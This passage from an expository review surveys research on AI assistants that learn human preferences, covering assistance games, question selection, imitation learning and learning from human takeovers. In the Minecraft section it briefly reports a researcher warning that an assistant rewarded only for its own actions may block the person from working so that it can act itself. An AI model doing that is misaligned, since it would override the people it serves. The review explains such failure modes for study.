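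This case also explains why no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee more. Choosing the k responses is a standard problem called maximum coverage, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum for it is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient way to learn a better code would also solve that problem.

### The cost of changing signals

How quickly the pair approaches the 63% share depends on how often she revises her code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues bound assistance regret by the sum of two parts, apart from a small allowance for bad luck: the shortfall of her plans, and the cost of the machine catching up whenever she changes them. Over T rounds, the shortfall of her plans grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. Her algorithm changes plans about √T times. A machine that learns by trial and error has a catch-up cost of about

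√(T × number of changes) = √(T × √T) = T^(3/4)

Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 changes and a loss of about 1,000. If she changed her plan in every round, the same formula would give a loss of 10,000, which is the most the pair could earn.

With a code agreed in advance, the machine doesn't have to relearn by trial and error. Before the game, she and the machine choose a random sequence of actions that means "new plan", and a list that matches further sequences to policies for the machine. When she changes her plan, she plays the opening sequence and then the one for the machine's new policy. With four actions each and 10,000 rounds, the opening sequence takes 14 actions and the second takes 4. The chance that the opening sequence ever occurs by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. Each change now adds regret only for the length of the message, so total regret grows in proportion to √T, again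 ignoring logarithms. During those 18 rounds she is purely teaching, because her actions need not serve her current preference.

These results describe long-run growth, not practical speed. If the unstated constants in the bounds are 1 and each player has four actions, the guarantee rules nothing out until the pair has played about 80 million rounds with the code, or more than 200 billion without it. The practical lesson for designers is to settle in advance what each button or gesture means and keep it the same even when the user's wishes vary from day to day.

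The guarantees also require that her preferences don't depend on what the pair has already done. They fail if an adversary can choose each preference after studying the pair's past play. With ten preferences and nine signals, the adversary can hold the pair to success in half of the rounds, although some fixed code would have succeeded in at least 90%. The guaranteed minimum, 63% of that rate, would be about 57%. The comic readers weren't adversaries, but their ratings did depend on what they had already seen, so the guarantees don't cover people like them.

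### Showing a person the code

An agreed code is useful only once the person knows it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, tested whether a robot arm can teach its code while it helps. Suppose a user wants a notepad that lies next to a marker. If she points the joystick straight at the notepad, the arm can't easily tell which of the two she wants. Pointing to the side of the notepad farther from the marker makes her choice clear. The arm guesses her target from her first input, then moves in the direction that would have indicated that target most clearly, as long as this doesn't take it too far from the best path. She can copy the movement next time.

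They compared this method with written instructions and with no guidance, with nine people in each group. A trial counted as a success if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than average. The demonstrations led to significantly more successes than no guidance in all three arrangements of the objects, and more than written instructions in two. The demonstrations also worked best for a deliberately odd code, in which small left-and-right movements meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "fetch the soup can".

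Eight of the nine people who saw the demonstrations adapted within one or two interactions. The ninth kept pushing the joystick against the arm's guidance to cancel it, and Jonnavittula and Losey suggest adding written instructions for such users. No group applied much of what it had learned to a new arrangement of objects. But the arm gave no assistance in that test, so people had little reason to signal clearly.

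## Learning while helping, and asking questions

The robot arm that taught people its code started to help as soon as it had guessed what the user wanted. In many methods of learning preferences, the machine first estimates θ and then acts on the estimate. A machine can also start helping while it is still unsure, learn from what the person does as it helps, and ask her when it needs more information.

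### Inferring first, or learning on the job

Suppose a robot is helping someone build a garden shed and thinks she is equally likely to want a flat roof or a pitched one. The shed has eight wall panels, which are the same for both designs, and four roof pieces, which differ. The robot gains 1 point for each piece it places correctly and loses 1 for each it places incorrectly. It has time to place twelve pieces. By the fourth, she will have cut a rafter that shows which roof she wants. Asking her a question would interrupt her and lose the robot 1 point.

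| What the robot does | Value |
|---|---|
| Watches until it is sure, then builds | 8 |
| Asks at the start, then builds | 11 |
| Builds the walls while watching, then the roof | 12 |

The third robot starts with the work that is useful under either design and leaves the roof until it knows more. It does not need to ask, because it will learn the answer before the choice of design matters.

If she were busy elsewhere and never cut the rafter, the robot would reach the roof still unsure of the design. Let p be the probability it assigns to the more likely design. Guessing is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) and asking is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot should ask only if p is below 7/8. If the robot won't be painting, a question about the paint colour would be worth nothing, however unsure it is of the answer.

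Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) that if the person's way of acting is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a POMDP. A good solution accounts for both the reward from an action and what the robot will learn from it, so the robot can ask, wait or work according to which is worth most, without separate rules for each.

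Inferring what a person wants before helping her is usually easier to compute than learning while helping, and it works nearly as well if the robot will build a hundred sheds for her. It does worst by comparison when the task is long, much of the work is the same whatever she wants, and her actions will show the robot how to do the rest.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

Earlier assistance games were too small to show whether this works in a realistic task. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a simplified version of Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the plan. Placing or breaking a block earns both players 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses them 1 if it doesn't. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The ones used come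 from houses that people designed in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of these back for testing.

Some of the work, such as digging the foundation, requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot.

An assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so not building was safer. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the game in a dangerous way, because the assistant may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

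Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or what she wants, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For every cell in the grid, the network gives a probability for each kind of block in the finished house. To choose an action, the assistant runs many simulations, each of which goes as follows:

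1. It tries an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state of the house and estimates the reward by averaging over what the plan might be.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. The network then estimates how much reward is still to come, and the assistant credits the result to the actions that led there.

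If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to stone in an empty cell, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere. The simulations also include the person's likely actions and how the network revises its predictions after them, so the assistant can account for information it will gain later.

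The assistant also learns from corrections. In one example, it had built the stone walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. The network's input includes which player last changed each cell, and in training it learned to predict the plan from the record of play so far. Walls are usually level, so one broken block is evidence about the whole row. The arm that learned from pushes needed a list of features from its designers, whereas this assistant learned what houses usually look like from examples. It would presumably have the same trouble with a house unlike any in its training as the arm has with a missing feature.

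Without memory, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, while the full version built about a quarter of it. After training, running the simulations during play made no difference because the network had already learned to choose well without them.

### Which model of the person to train with

An assistant needs a lot of practice, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with simulated people. They compared eight simulated people of three types. Some maximised the reward, including one that made random errors, as a noisily rational person would. Others copied recordings of five real people over 18 sessions. The rest were hybrids that stayed close to the recorded behaviour but also planned ahead.

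After ten minutes of building alone, real people had finished 80% of the house. The reward-maximisers had finished at least 99%, the copiers 30–41% and the hybrids 66–75%. The copiers predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated. When paired with the full range of simulated people, assistants trained with the hybrids did best. Those trained with the reward-maximisers, which follow the noisily rational model that many inference methods rely on, did worst.

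Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that imitate. One works like autocomplete: it learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict what a builder will do next, and acts when it is confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to copy a human expert who had assisted in half of the recorded sessions. All three worked with the best hybrid on houses they had never seen:

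| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that copied an expert, and with a human expert, in varying order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from their corrections.

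The copying assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so its poor results may be due as much to scarce data as to the method. The study shows that a machine can learn while helping in a task with a huge number of possible goals. But none of the other assistants worked out the plan before building, so the study doesn't measure how much learning while helping improves on inferring the plan first.

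*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues against inferring a person's reward function because an assistant that gets it slightly wrong can do direct harm. It bases assistance instead on empowerment, which is roughly how much influence a person has over what happens next. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the machine still infers the reward function, but it also treats the user's biases as unknown and accounts for its uncertainty about both when it plans.

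### Acting in order to find out

A machine that learns while it helps may act mainly to get information. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), two software agents move around a grid and share a reward for collecting one of two kinds of object. Only one agent, the principal, knows which kind. The agents have no language, so they can communicate only by moving.

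When the principal was penalised for each step, it made a few revealing moves and the assistant did nearly all the collecting. When each agent could see only one cell around itself, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target. In another experiment, the assistant already knew the target half of the time, so the principal had less reason to reveal it unprompted, and the assistant learned to ask. In a user study, people scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

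The reward in these games depends on the whole episode, so asking a question can increase the reward later. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, lacks this incentive. It teaches a model to produce the single response that raters prefer, which discourages the model from asking what the user meant. They propose, but have not yet tried, treating a whole conversation as an assistance game, with a hidden task and a reward for completing it.

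### A question she can answer

Robots that learn by asking usually show a person two movements and ask which she prefers. *Learning Preferences* (2022) finds that such comparisons can improve on inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone. But each answer gives at most one bit of information, so it matters which two movements the robot shows.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a robot that picks questions only to rule out as many possibilities as it can may ask ones the user can't answer reliably. Suppose a robot that clears plates could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and has no information about which speed the user prefers. To split the range in half, it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half of the range, but she can't tell the two speeds apart.

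The rule at fault is *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most weight from the possible values of θ. An answer multiplies the weight of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have given it. If the two options look the same to her, that probability is one half for every θ, so either answer removes half of the total weight, the most that a two-way question can be expected to remove. But the robot learns nothing, because all the weights have halved equally and rescaling them to sum to one restores their earlier values. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing her the same movement twice is an optimal question under this rule. They say the rule has worked in practice because the software that searches for the best question tends to get stuck on one that scores lower.

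They recommend choosing by *information gain* instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is how unsure the robot is about her answer. The second is how unsure she would be, averaged over the preferences she might have. The best question is one she can answer with confidence but whose answer the robot can't predict.

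Suppose the robot considers only two equally likely preferences, about 3 metres per second and about 7. She picks the speed closer to her preference 52% of the time when the choice is between 4.9 and 5.1, and 95% of the time when it is between 3 and 7. When the choice is between 5 metres per second and barely moving, she picks the faster speed 99% of the time, whichever preference she has.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Her uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
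|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 7? | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 or barely moving? | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both rules reject the last question, which is easy but pointless. Only information gain distinguishes the first from the second.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching past obstacles, with 100 random settings of θ. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting them reply "about equal" also reduced wrong answers.

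They then put 30 questions, half from each rule and in mixed order, to 15 people in two of the simulations and to 12 people with a real robot. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This preference matters more than the ease of the questions because it concerns what the robot does.

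The robot relies on the noisily rational model to predict which questions a person will find hard, so if the model is wrong about her, some of its "easy" questions will be difficult.

### When to stop

Every question takes time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. They prove that the robot should stop asking as soon as every available question has a gain smaller than its penalty. Several questions together can't be worth asking when no single one is, because their answers overlap. A series of answers never reveals more than the sum of what each would reveal if the robot asked that question now.

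Suppose a question must yield more than 0.3 bits of information to be worth asking. Asking "3 or 7?" for the first time yields 0.71 bits, so the robot asks. If she answers 3, the probability that she prefers the slower speed rises to 95%. Asking again would yield only 0.17 bits, so the robot stops.

The rule weighs information against effort, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. It also counts information about θ that won't affect what the robot does. For example, a robot that will never paint the shed would still ask about the colour of the paint if the answer were worth a full bit. A machine that chose its questions by their effect on the reward, as in the shed example, wouldn't ask about the colour, but it would need much more computation to work out how each possible answer would change its plans.

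### What people make of a machine that asks

Early experiments on robots that ask questions used a small humanoid called Simon. People used coloured paper shapes to teach it concepts such as "house", which was a pink triangle on top of a square. Simon kept a list of every definition that fitted the examples so far, and asked about the arrangement on which those definitions disagreed most. This rule resembles the one that failed with the plates, but Simon's teacher knew the definition and could always answer.

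In a pilot study for *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz compared two versions of the robot Simon, one that asked questions and one that only received examples. Simon couldn't speak, so it asked by pointing at a piece, looking towards a possible replacement and lighting up its ears in the right colour. The questions seemed likely to make teaching more accurate and efficient, but there were signs that teachers found the interaction unbalanced, with the robot leading too much. The version that asked questions also shrugged when it was unsure, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of the questions.

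In a larger experiment, reported in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) varied who controlled the questions. Each of 24 people taught four versions of Simon, which could now talk. One never asked questions, one asked after every example, one asked only under certain conditions, and one asked only when the teacher invited it to. All three versions that asked questions learned more accurately and from fewer examples than the version that never asked. People also preferred these three and found them more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach.

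A constant stream of questions still made the interaction undesirable, and letting the teacher decide when the robot could ask seemed to suit people better. This keeps her in charge of the conversation, but it relies on her noticing when the robot is uncertain.

Later work has looked at what people learn about a robot from its questions. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. It has learned to stack them but isn't sure how high to carry them, so it shows a person two movements at different heights. If it stacks the dishes in only one of them, the person may conclude that it has learned nothing about stacking. If it stacks them in both, the person's answer is about height alone, and they can also see what the robot has already learned. The paper proposes that robots balance getting information with revealing what they have learned. In its tests, robots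 that considered the person's point of view learned as quickly as those using existing methods.

A machine doesn't always choose the best questions to ask. It asks about what it is most uncertain of, while a teacher knows the answer and can go straight to the machine's mistakes. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a robot learned faster from lessons its teachers chose than from its own questions. The advantage of asking therefore depends on the teacher, and Simon's questions helped people who would otherwise have chosen worse examples.

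### Learning from her work and her feedback together

Questions and ratings also interrupt a person's work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that people may give a robot less feedback as a collaboration goes on. They propose that the robot also learn from the person's own share of the work.

In their task, a robot arm hands over ingredients and a person puts them on a pizza. Both know the recipe, but only she knows in what order she wants the ingredients and how many she is happy to have in front of her at once. She can press one button to approve of what the robot has just done and another to disapprove. The robot learns from two kinds of evidence:

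- *Explicit feedback* is a button press. Approval means that the robot's action was better than the alternatives it had, and disapproval means that one of the alternatives would have been better.
- *Implicit feedback* is whatever she does to the pizza. The robot assumes that she preferred it to the other things she could have done.

The implicit kind is useful only because Candon and colleagues assume that the same weights govern both what she does and what she wants from the robot. If she puts the cheese on before the sauce, she probably wants the robot to bring the cheese first. A person who likes to work one way and be helped another would mislead the robot.

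In a simulation of 100 people making ten pizzas each, the error in the robot's estimated weights was 0.15 when it learned from both buttons and actions, 0.25 with buttons only and 0.24 with actions only. The advantage of combining them was statistically significant, but the simulated people pressed a button after every step and never pressed the wrong one. The error was also higher when the robot assumed the wrong β, the measure of how reliably people act, especially when it treated erratic people as careful. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it.

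With 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, the differences were smaller and less certain:

| Feedback | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| Her actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The overall effect on the error was only a trend (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues, who did not test any two conditions against each other, advise caution in interpreting it. The clearest result is that buttons alone did poorly, with an error significantly above the average of the three conditions. Adding button feedback to the user's actions lowered the error slightly, but the share of conflicting robot actions was, if anything, a little higher. So there is no good evidence from real users that deliberate feedback added anything to watching them work.

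The buttons may have had too little chance to help. People pressed them only when they chose to, with occasional reminders, and three pizzas gave the robot far less to learn from than the ten in simulation. The robot also didn't adapt during the session, because the researchers estimated people's preferences afterwards from recordings. Seeing the robot improve after a correction might have given people more reason to press the buttons.

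## Takeovers as training data, compared with recorded demonstrations

The pizza robot's learning method estimated a person's preferences, which a robot could then use to choose its actions. Many robots instead learn a policy directly by copying what a person does.

In behaviour cloning, the usual method, a person records herself doing the task many times, and a neural network learns to predict her action in each recorded situation. This is the passive arrangement, because the robot does nothing while she demonstrates. In the active arrangement, the robot attempts the task, she takes over when it goes wrong, and her takeovers become training data. Comparing the two is a fairly direct test of coverage, the advantage a machine gets from collecting data in situations it creates itself.

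### How small errors compound

A skilled driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving show little of what to do near the edge. If a car trained to copy her steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge, where it has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the car picks the wrong action 1% of the time in situations like those in the recordings, and a drive lasts 100 steps. It spends an average of one step in error if it gets back on course immediately after each mistake, but 37 if its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the drive.

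*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives general bounds for a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the error rate is ε, a cloned policy's total penalty can exceed that of the expert it copies by up to εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is as bad as failing at every step, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper cites examples in which the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

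Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the machine trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The machine runs this policy, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action she would have taken.
3. The machine adds these labels to all its earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

If the car tends to drift towards the edge of the lane, the training data will include the expert's labels for what to do there. The extra cost is then at most uεT plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it. If she can undo any mistake almost immediately, u is about 1 and the main term is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a mistake can put the car in a ditch, u may be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

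The two bounds also use different error rates, with ε measured in situations the expert gets into for cloning and in situations the learner gets into for DAgger. The learner's situations may be more varied and harder to learn.

### When recordings are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if the network minimises the logarithmic loss instead of the number of wrong predictions. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the expert's action, and it is already common in practice.

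Their argument considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let R be the most reward that a run can earn. The learner loses reward only in runs where it departs from what the expert would do, so

lost reward ≤ R × P(the learner ever departs from the expert)

Until the learner first departs from the expert, both go through the same situations, so the recordings contain the relevant data. After that, the learner may have no data to rely on, but R is the most it can lose. Foster and colleagues prove that the probability of a departure falls in proportion to the number of recordings. It doesn't grow with the length of the run, provided that the same network chooses the action at every step. If the maximum reward for a run is 100 and the learner departs from the expert in 1% of runs, it loses at most 1 on average, the same as for DAgger.

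This is compatible with the older bound, which starts from an error rate per step. A learner with an independent 1% chance of error at each step will depart from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step runs.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general, even when mistakes are easy to undo. These results assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the run's length, and interaction doesn't generally remove that penalty.

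In tests with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss. But the expert in these tests was a neural network with the same design as the learner, so the learner could represent it exactly. A human driver is less consistent and sees things that the car's sensors miss.

Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first move is too complicated to copy, but the mistakes that follow from getting it wrong are easy to fix. Cloning has to master the first move, while an interactive learner can just learn the fix. In another example, one situation would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert is following, but she never gets into it. A learner that goes there on purpose needs only a few attempts to identify her policy. DAgger wouldn't do this because it doesn't seek out informative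 situations.

### Steering angles and the price of a label

A copied steering angle will almost never match the original exactly, so the outcome depends on whether small differences grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple cloned policies, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If each step increased a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this in general, but cloning does avoid it if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. A demonstrator who deliberately starts from awkward positions might therefore provide some of the coverage that takeovers do.

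The comparison also depends on how researchers measure the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count the runs that she labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual situations. Neighbouring situations in a run are often similar, so their version of DAgger has her label just one per run before updating the policy.

Let C be the cost of such a label relative to one recorded step of a demonstration, and μ the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the expert takes over afterwards. Li and Zhang's guarantee for the interactive method is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/μ. If a run can earn up to R = 100 and μ is 5, then R/μ is 20, so an interactive label could cost several times as much as a recorded step and still be worthwhile.

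In simulated control tasks with software experts, the interactive method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. With human experts, an interactive label could take much more effort than a step of a demonstration, because a person asked about an isolated moment must first work out what is happening, whereas each demonstrated step follows from the one before. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of human control may take less effort than labelling each of its steps separately.

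### Learning from takeovers

DAgger can require a person to turn a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In some versions, control instead switches at random between her and the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that random switching feels like a lag in the controls and makes people steer differently. In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the person decides when to take control:

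1. She demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy by cloning.
2. The robot runs the policy while she watches.
3. When she judges that it has entered an unsafe situation, she takes over and steers it back to safety. She keeps full control until she hands it back.
4. The system stores her actions during the takeover, together with what the robot's sensors detected.
5. The robot retrains on all the data so far and tries again.

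Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each received up to 2,000 more per round for five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the machine controlled the car more of the time, possibly because the lag made people's labels worse.

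Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once in about a kilometre of driving. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once over a similar distance, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers caution that this test was small.

Cloning received at least as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so extra data can't explain HG-DAgger's advantage. But counting actions leaves out the time people spent watching. If a person was in control for 10% of the steps, she would have to pay attention for 20,000 steps to provide 2,000 actions.

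### Going back, and stepping in sooner

Takeovers are often a small part of the training data, so they may have little effect on a robot that learns equally from every step. Intervention Weighted Regression, introduced by Mandlekar and colleagues in 2020, gives them more weight. If takeovers make up 5% of the data, each takeover step must count 19 times as much as an ordinary one for takeovers to count as much as everything else combined.

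What the person does during a takeover matters too. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that even with over 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised policies put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time. They argue that demonstrations contain too few mistakes and recoveries. In DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes show a recovery from a mistake.

In HG-DAgger, the operator usually continues the task from wherever the robot went wrong. In RaC, she first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, and the episode ends there. Going back makes no progress on the task, but it is easier to learn than going forward because more end positions are acceptable. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways before the robot starts, but it can hang correctly in only a few. Going back also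 lets the robot try again. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the robot succeeds within three attempts about 94% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a two-armed robot that hung shirts, sealed container lids and packed takeaway boxes. The robot succeeded more often with RaC, and improved faster with more data, than when trained on full demonstrations alone or with HG-DAgger-style takeovers. All three methods used the same learning objective, so the difference came from the kind of data. RaC also outperformed the best earlier system using a tenth of the data collection time, though differences between the two robots may account for some of this advantage.

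The operator could also step in before anything goes wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows where the robot arm plans to move over the next 1.5 seconds. If the plan looks wrong, she takes over. While she is in control, the robot keeps making plans without carrying them out. Training pairs each rejected plan with what the arm actually did next, and teaches the policy to favour the actual movement.

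This method, PHIL, had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 44% for HG-DAgger, when both used a policy that learned each task from scratch. With a pretrained robot model, the rates were 77% and 58%. PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both when the operator steps in and how the robot learns, so Jiang and colleagues also varied these separately. The average success rates over four tasks, with the fewest demonstrations, were:

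| | Robot copies her actions | Robot favours her actions over its rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only the robot | 37% | 31% |
| She also sees its plan | 40% | 54% |

The preview made little difference to a robot that only copied her, and learning from rejected plans didn't help without the preview. A mixture of two episodes with the preview and three without it raised the copying robot's success rate to 52%, almost as high as PHIL's, but the same mixture cut PHIL's rate to 12%. Copying may therefore be the safer choice when an operator sometimes steps in early and sometimes late.

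Early takeovers also led to about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries, in which the robot backed away or restarted when nothing was wrong. RaC's recoveries are useful after a mistake, but a robot trained on many of them can learn to make them at the wrong time. Giving takeovers extra weight could make this worse.

Predictive Preference Learning (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) had earlier used a preview in simulated driving and robot tasks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the method also applies the preference shown by a takeover to situations the robot predicts it would have reached. One takeover can then teach the robot about several future moments.

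### Treating a takeover as a penalty

The methods above assume that the person's actions are worth copying. RLIF, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only her decision to step in. It gives the robot's action just before a takeover a reward of −1 and all its other actions 0. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, a policy that makes takeovers rare. The person doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as she can tell when it is going badly. But the robot receives no penalty for faults she misses, and it is penalised for a good action if she takes over needlessly.

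In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tested RLIF with software in the role of the person. When the software performed at only about 20% of the best level, RLIF scored 89 on a hopping task and 115 on a walking task, where 100 is roughly expert performance. DAgger, which imitated the same software, scored 20 and 12. But RLIF scored 21 on a running task. The software also used estimates of future reward to determine when to take over, so its takeovers may have been more informative than a real person's.

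HIL-SERL, another 2024 system from Luo and colleagues, adds a reward for completing the task. The robot practises by itself, and its training data includes a person's demonstrations and corrections. Because the robot is trained to succeed rather than to imitate her, it can become better at the task than she is.

### Letting the machine request a takeover

In all these methods, someone has to watch the robot constantly and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger isn't suitable where people can't do this. A robot that could detect when it needed help would let the person do something else until then.

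One possible signal is disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement whenever a person took over, and set a threshold at its average over the last quarter of takeovers. Cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. The researchers used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but proposed using it to decide when a safer controller should take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead requests human help based on how new and how risky a situation is, within a set budget.

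Xue and colleagues found problems with two common ways of deciding when a system should request help. In a driving example, a system that requested help when it was uncertain failed to do so at a dangerous moment. They point out that a network's uncertainty about a danger can disappear after a few encounters with it. Another system, which learned to predict human takeovers, requested help when the car was safe, probably because people are overcautious near hazards.

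In AGSA, a separate program decides when to request a takeover. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this takeover went better than the last one. The program learns from these answers. The driving policy receives a penalty for the action before each takeover, as in RLIF, and never copies the person's steering.

### Comparisons that count human effort

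Most learners improve with more data, so a fair test must give the cloned robot as much of the person's time as the robot that learns from takeovers. Jiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't do this, because it adds five correction episodes to one robot's training and nothing to the other's. However, they also trained the pretrained model on 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations. Their results therefore allow a comparison between adding corrections to the first ten demonstrations and adding more demonstrations:

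| Training data | Fold a towel | Put a carrot in a pot | Put a lemon in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 32% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 demonstrations | 36% | 56% | 4% |
| 30 demonstrations | 60% | 56% | 0% |
| 10, plus 5 HG-DAgger episodes | 32% | 56% | 68% |
| 10, plus 5 PHIL episodes | 64% | 56% | 92% |

The lemon task shows the clearest benefit from coverage. With 30 demonstrations, the robot completed about half of the task's stages on average but never the whole task. Five episodes of either kind of correction fixed most of this shortfall. On the carrot task, ten more demonstrations worked as well as five correction episodes, and on the towel task, HG-DAgger's corrections added nothing. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The amount of data is also measured in episodes instead of minutes, and a correction episode may take longer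 than a demonstration.

Xue and colleagues' driving study is stricter because it counts every step in which a person was watching or driving. Students who were new to the simulator trained cars with several methods. The trained cars then drove on new roads without help:

| Method | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 7% |
| PVP (values her actions above its own) | 20,000 | 17% |
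| RLIF | 20,000 | 19% |
| Asks when uncertain | 17,300 | 0% |
| Asks when it predicts a takeover | 9,400 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% |

Cloning used the most human time, but three of the active methods did better. The two simpler ways of requesting help did worse than cloning, so saving human time is no advantage if the machine requests help at the wrong moments.

The researchers added random control lag and speed changes, which favours methods that don't rely on good steering. Cloning might do much better with skilled drivers and normal controls. AGSA's count seems to leave out the time people spent answering its questions. AGSA's cars also had more safety violations per drive than the cloned ones (5.8 compared with 2.2), perhaps because they travelled further before failing.

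Participants also rated the effort of supervising from 1 to 5. They rated the concentration required at 1.6 for AGSA, 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF, and stress at 2.0 for AGSA, 3.5 for PVP and 4.3 for RLIF. Methods that use the same number of human steps may therefore differ in how tiring they are, and constant supervision seems especially demanding.

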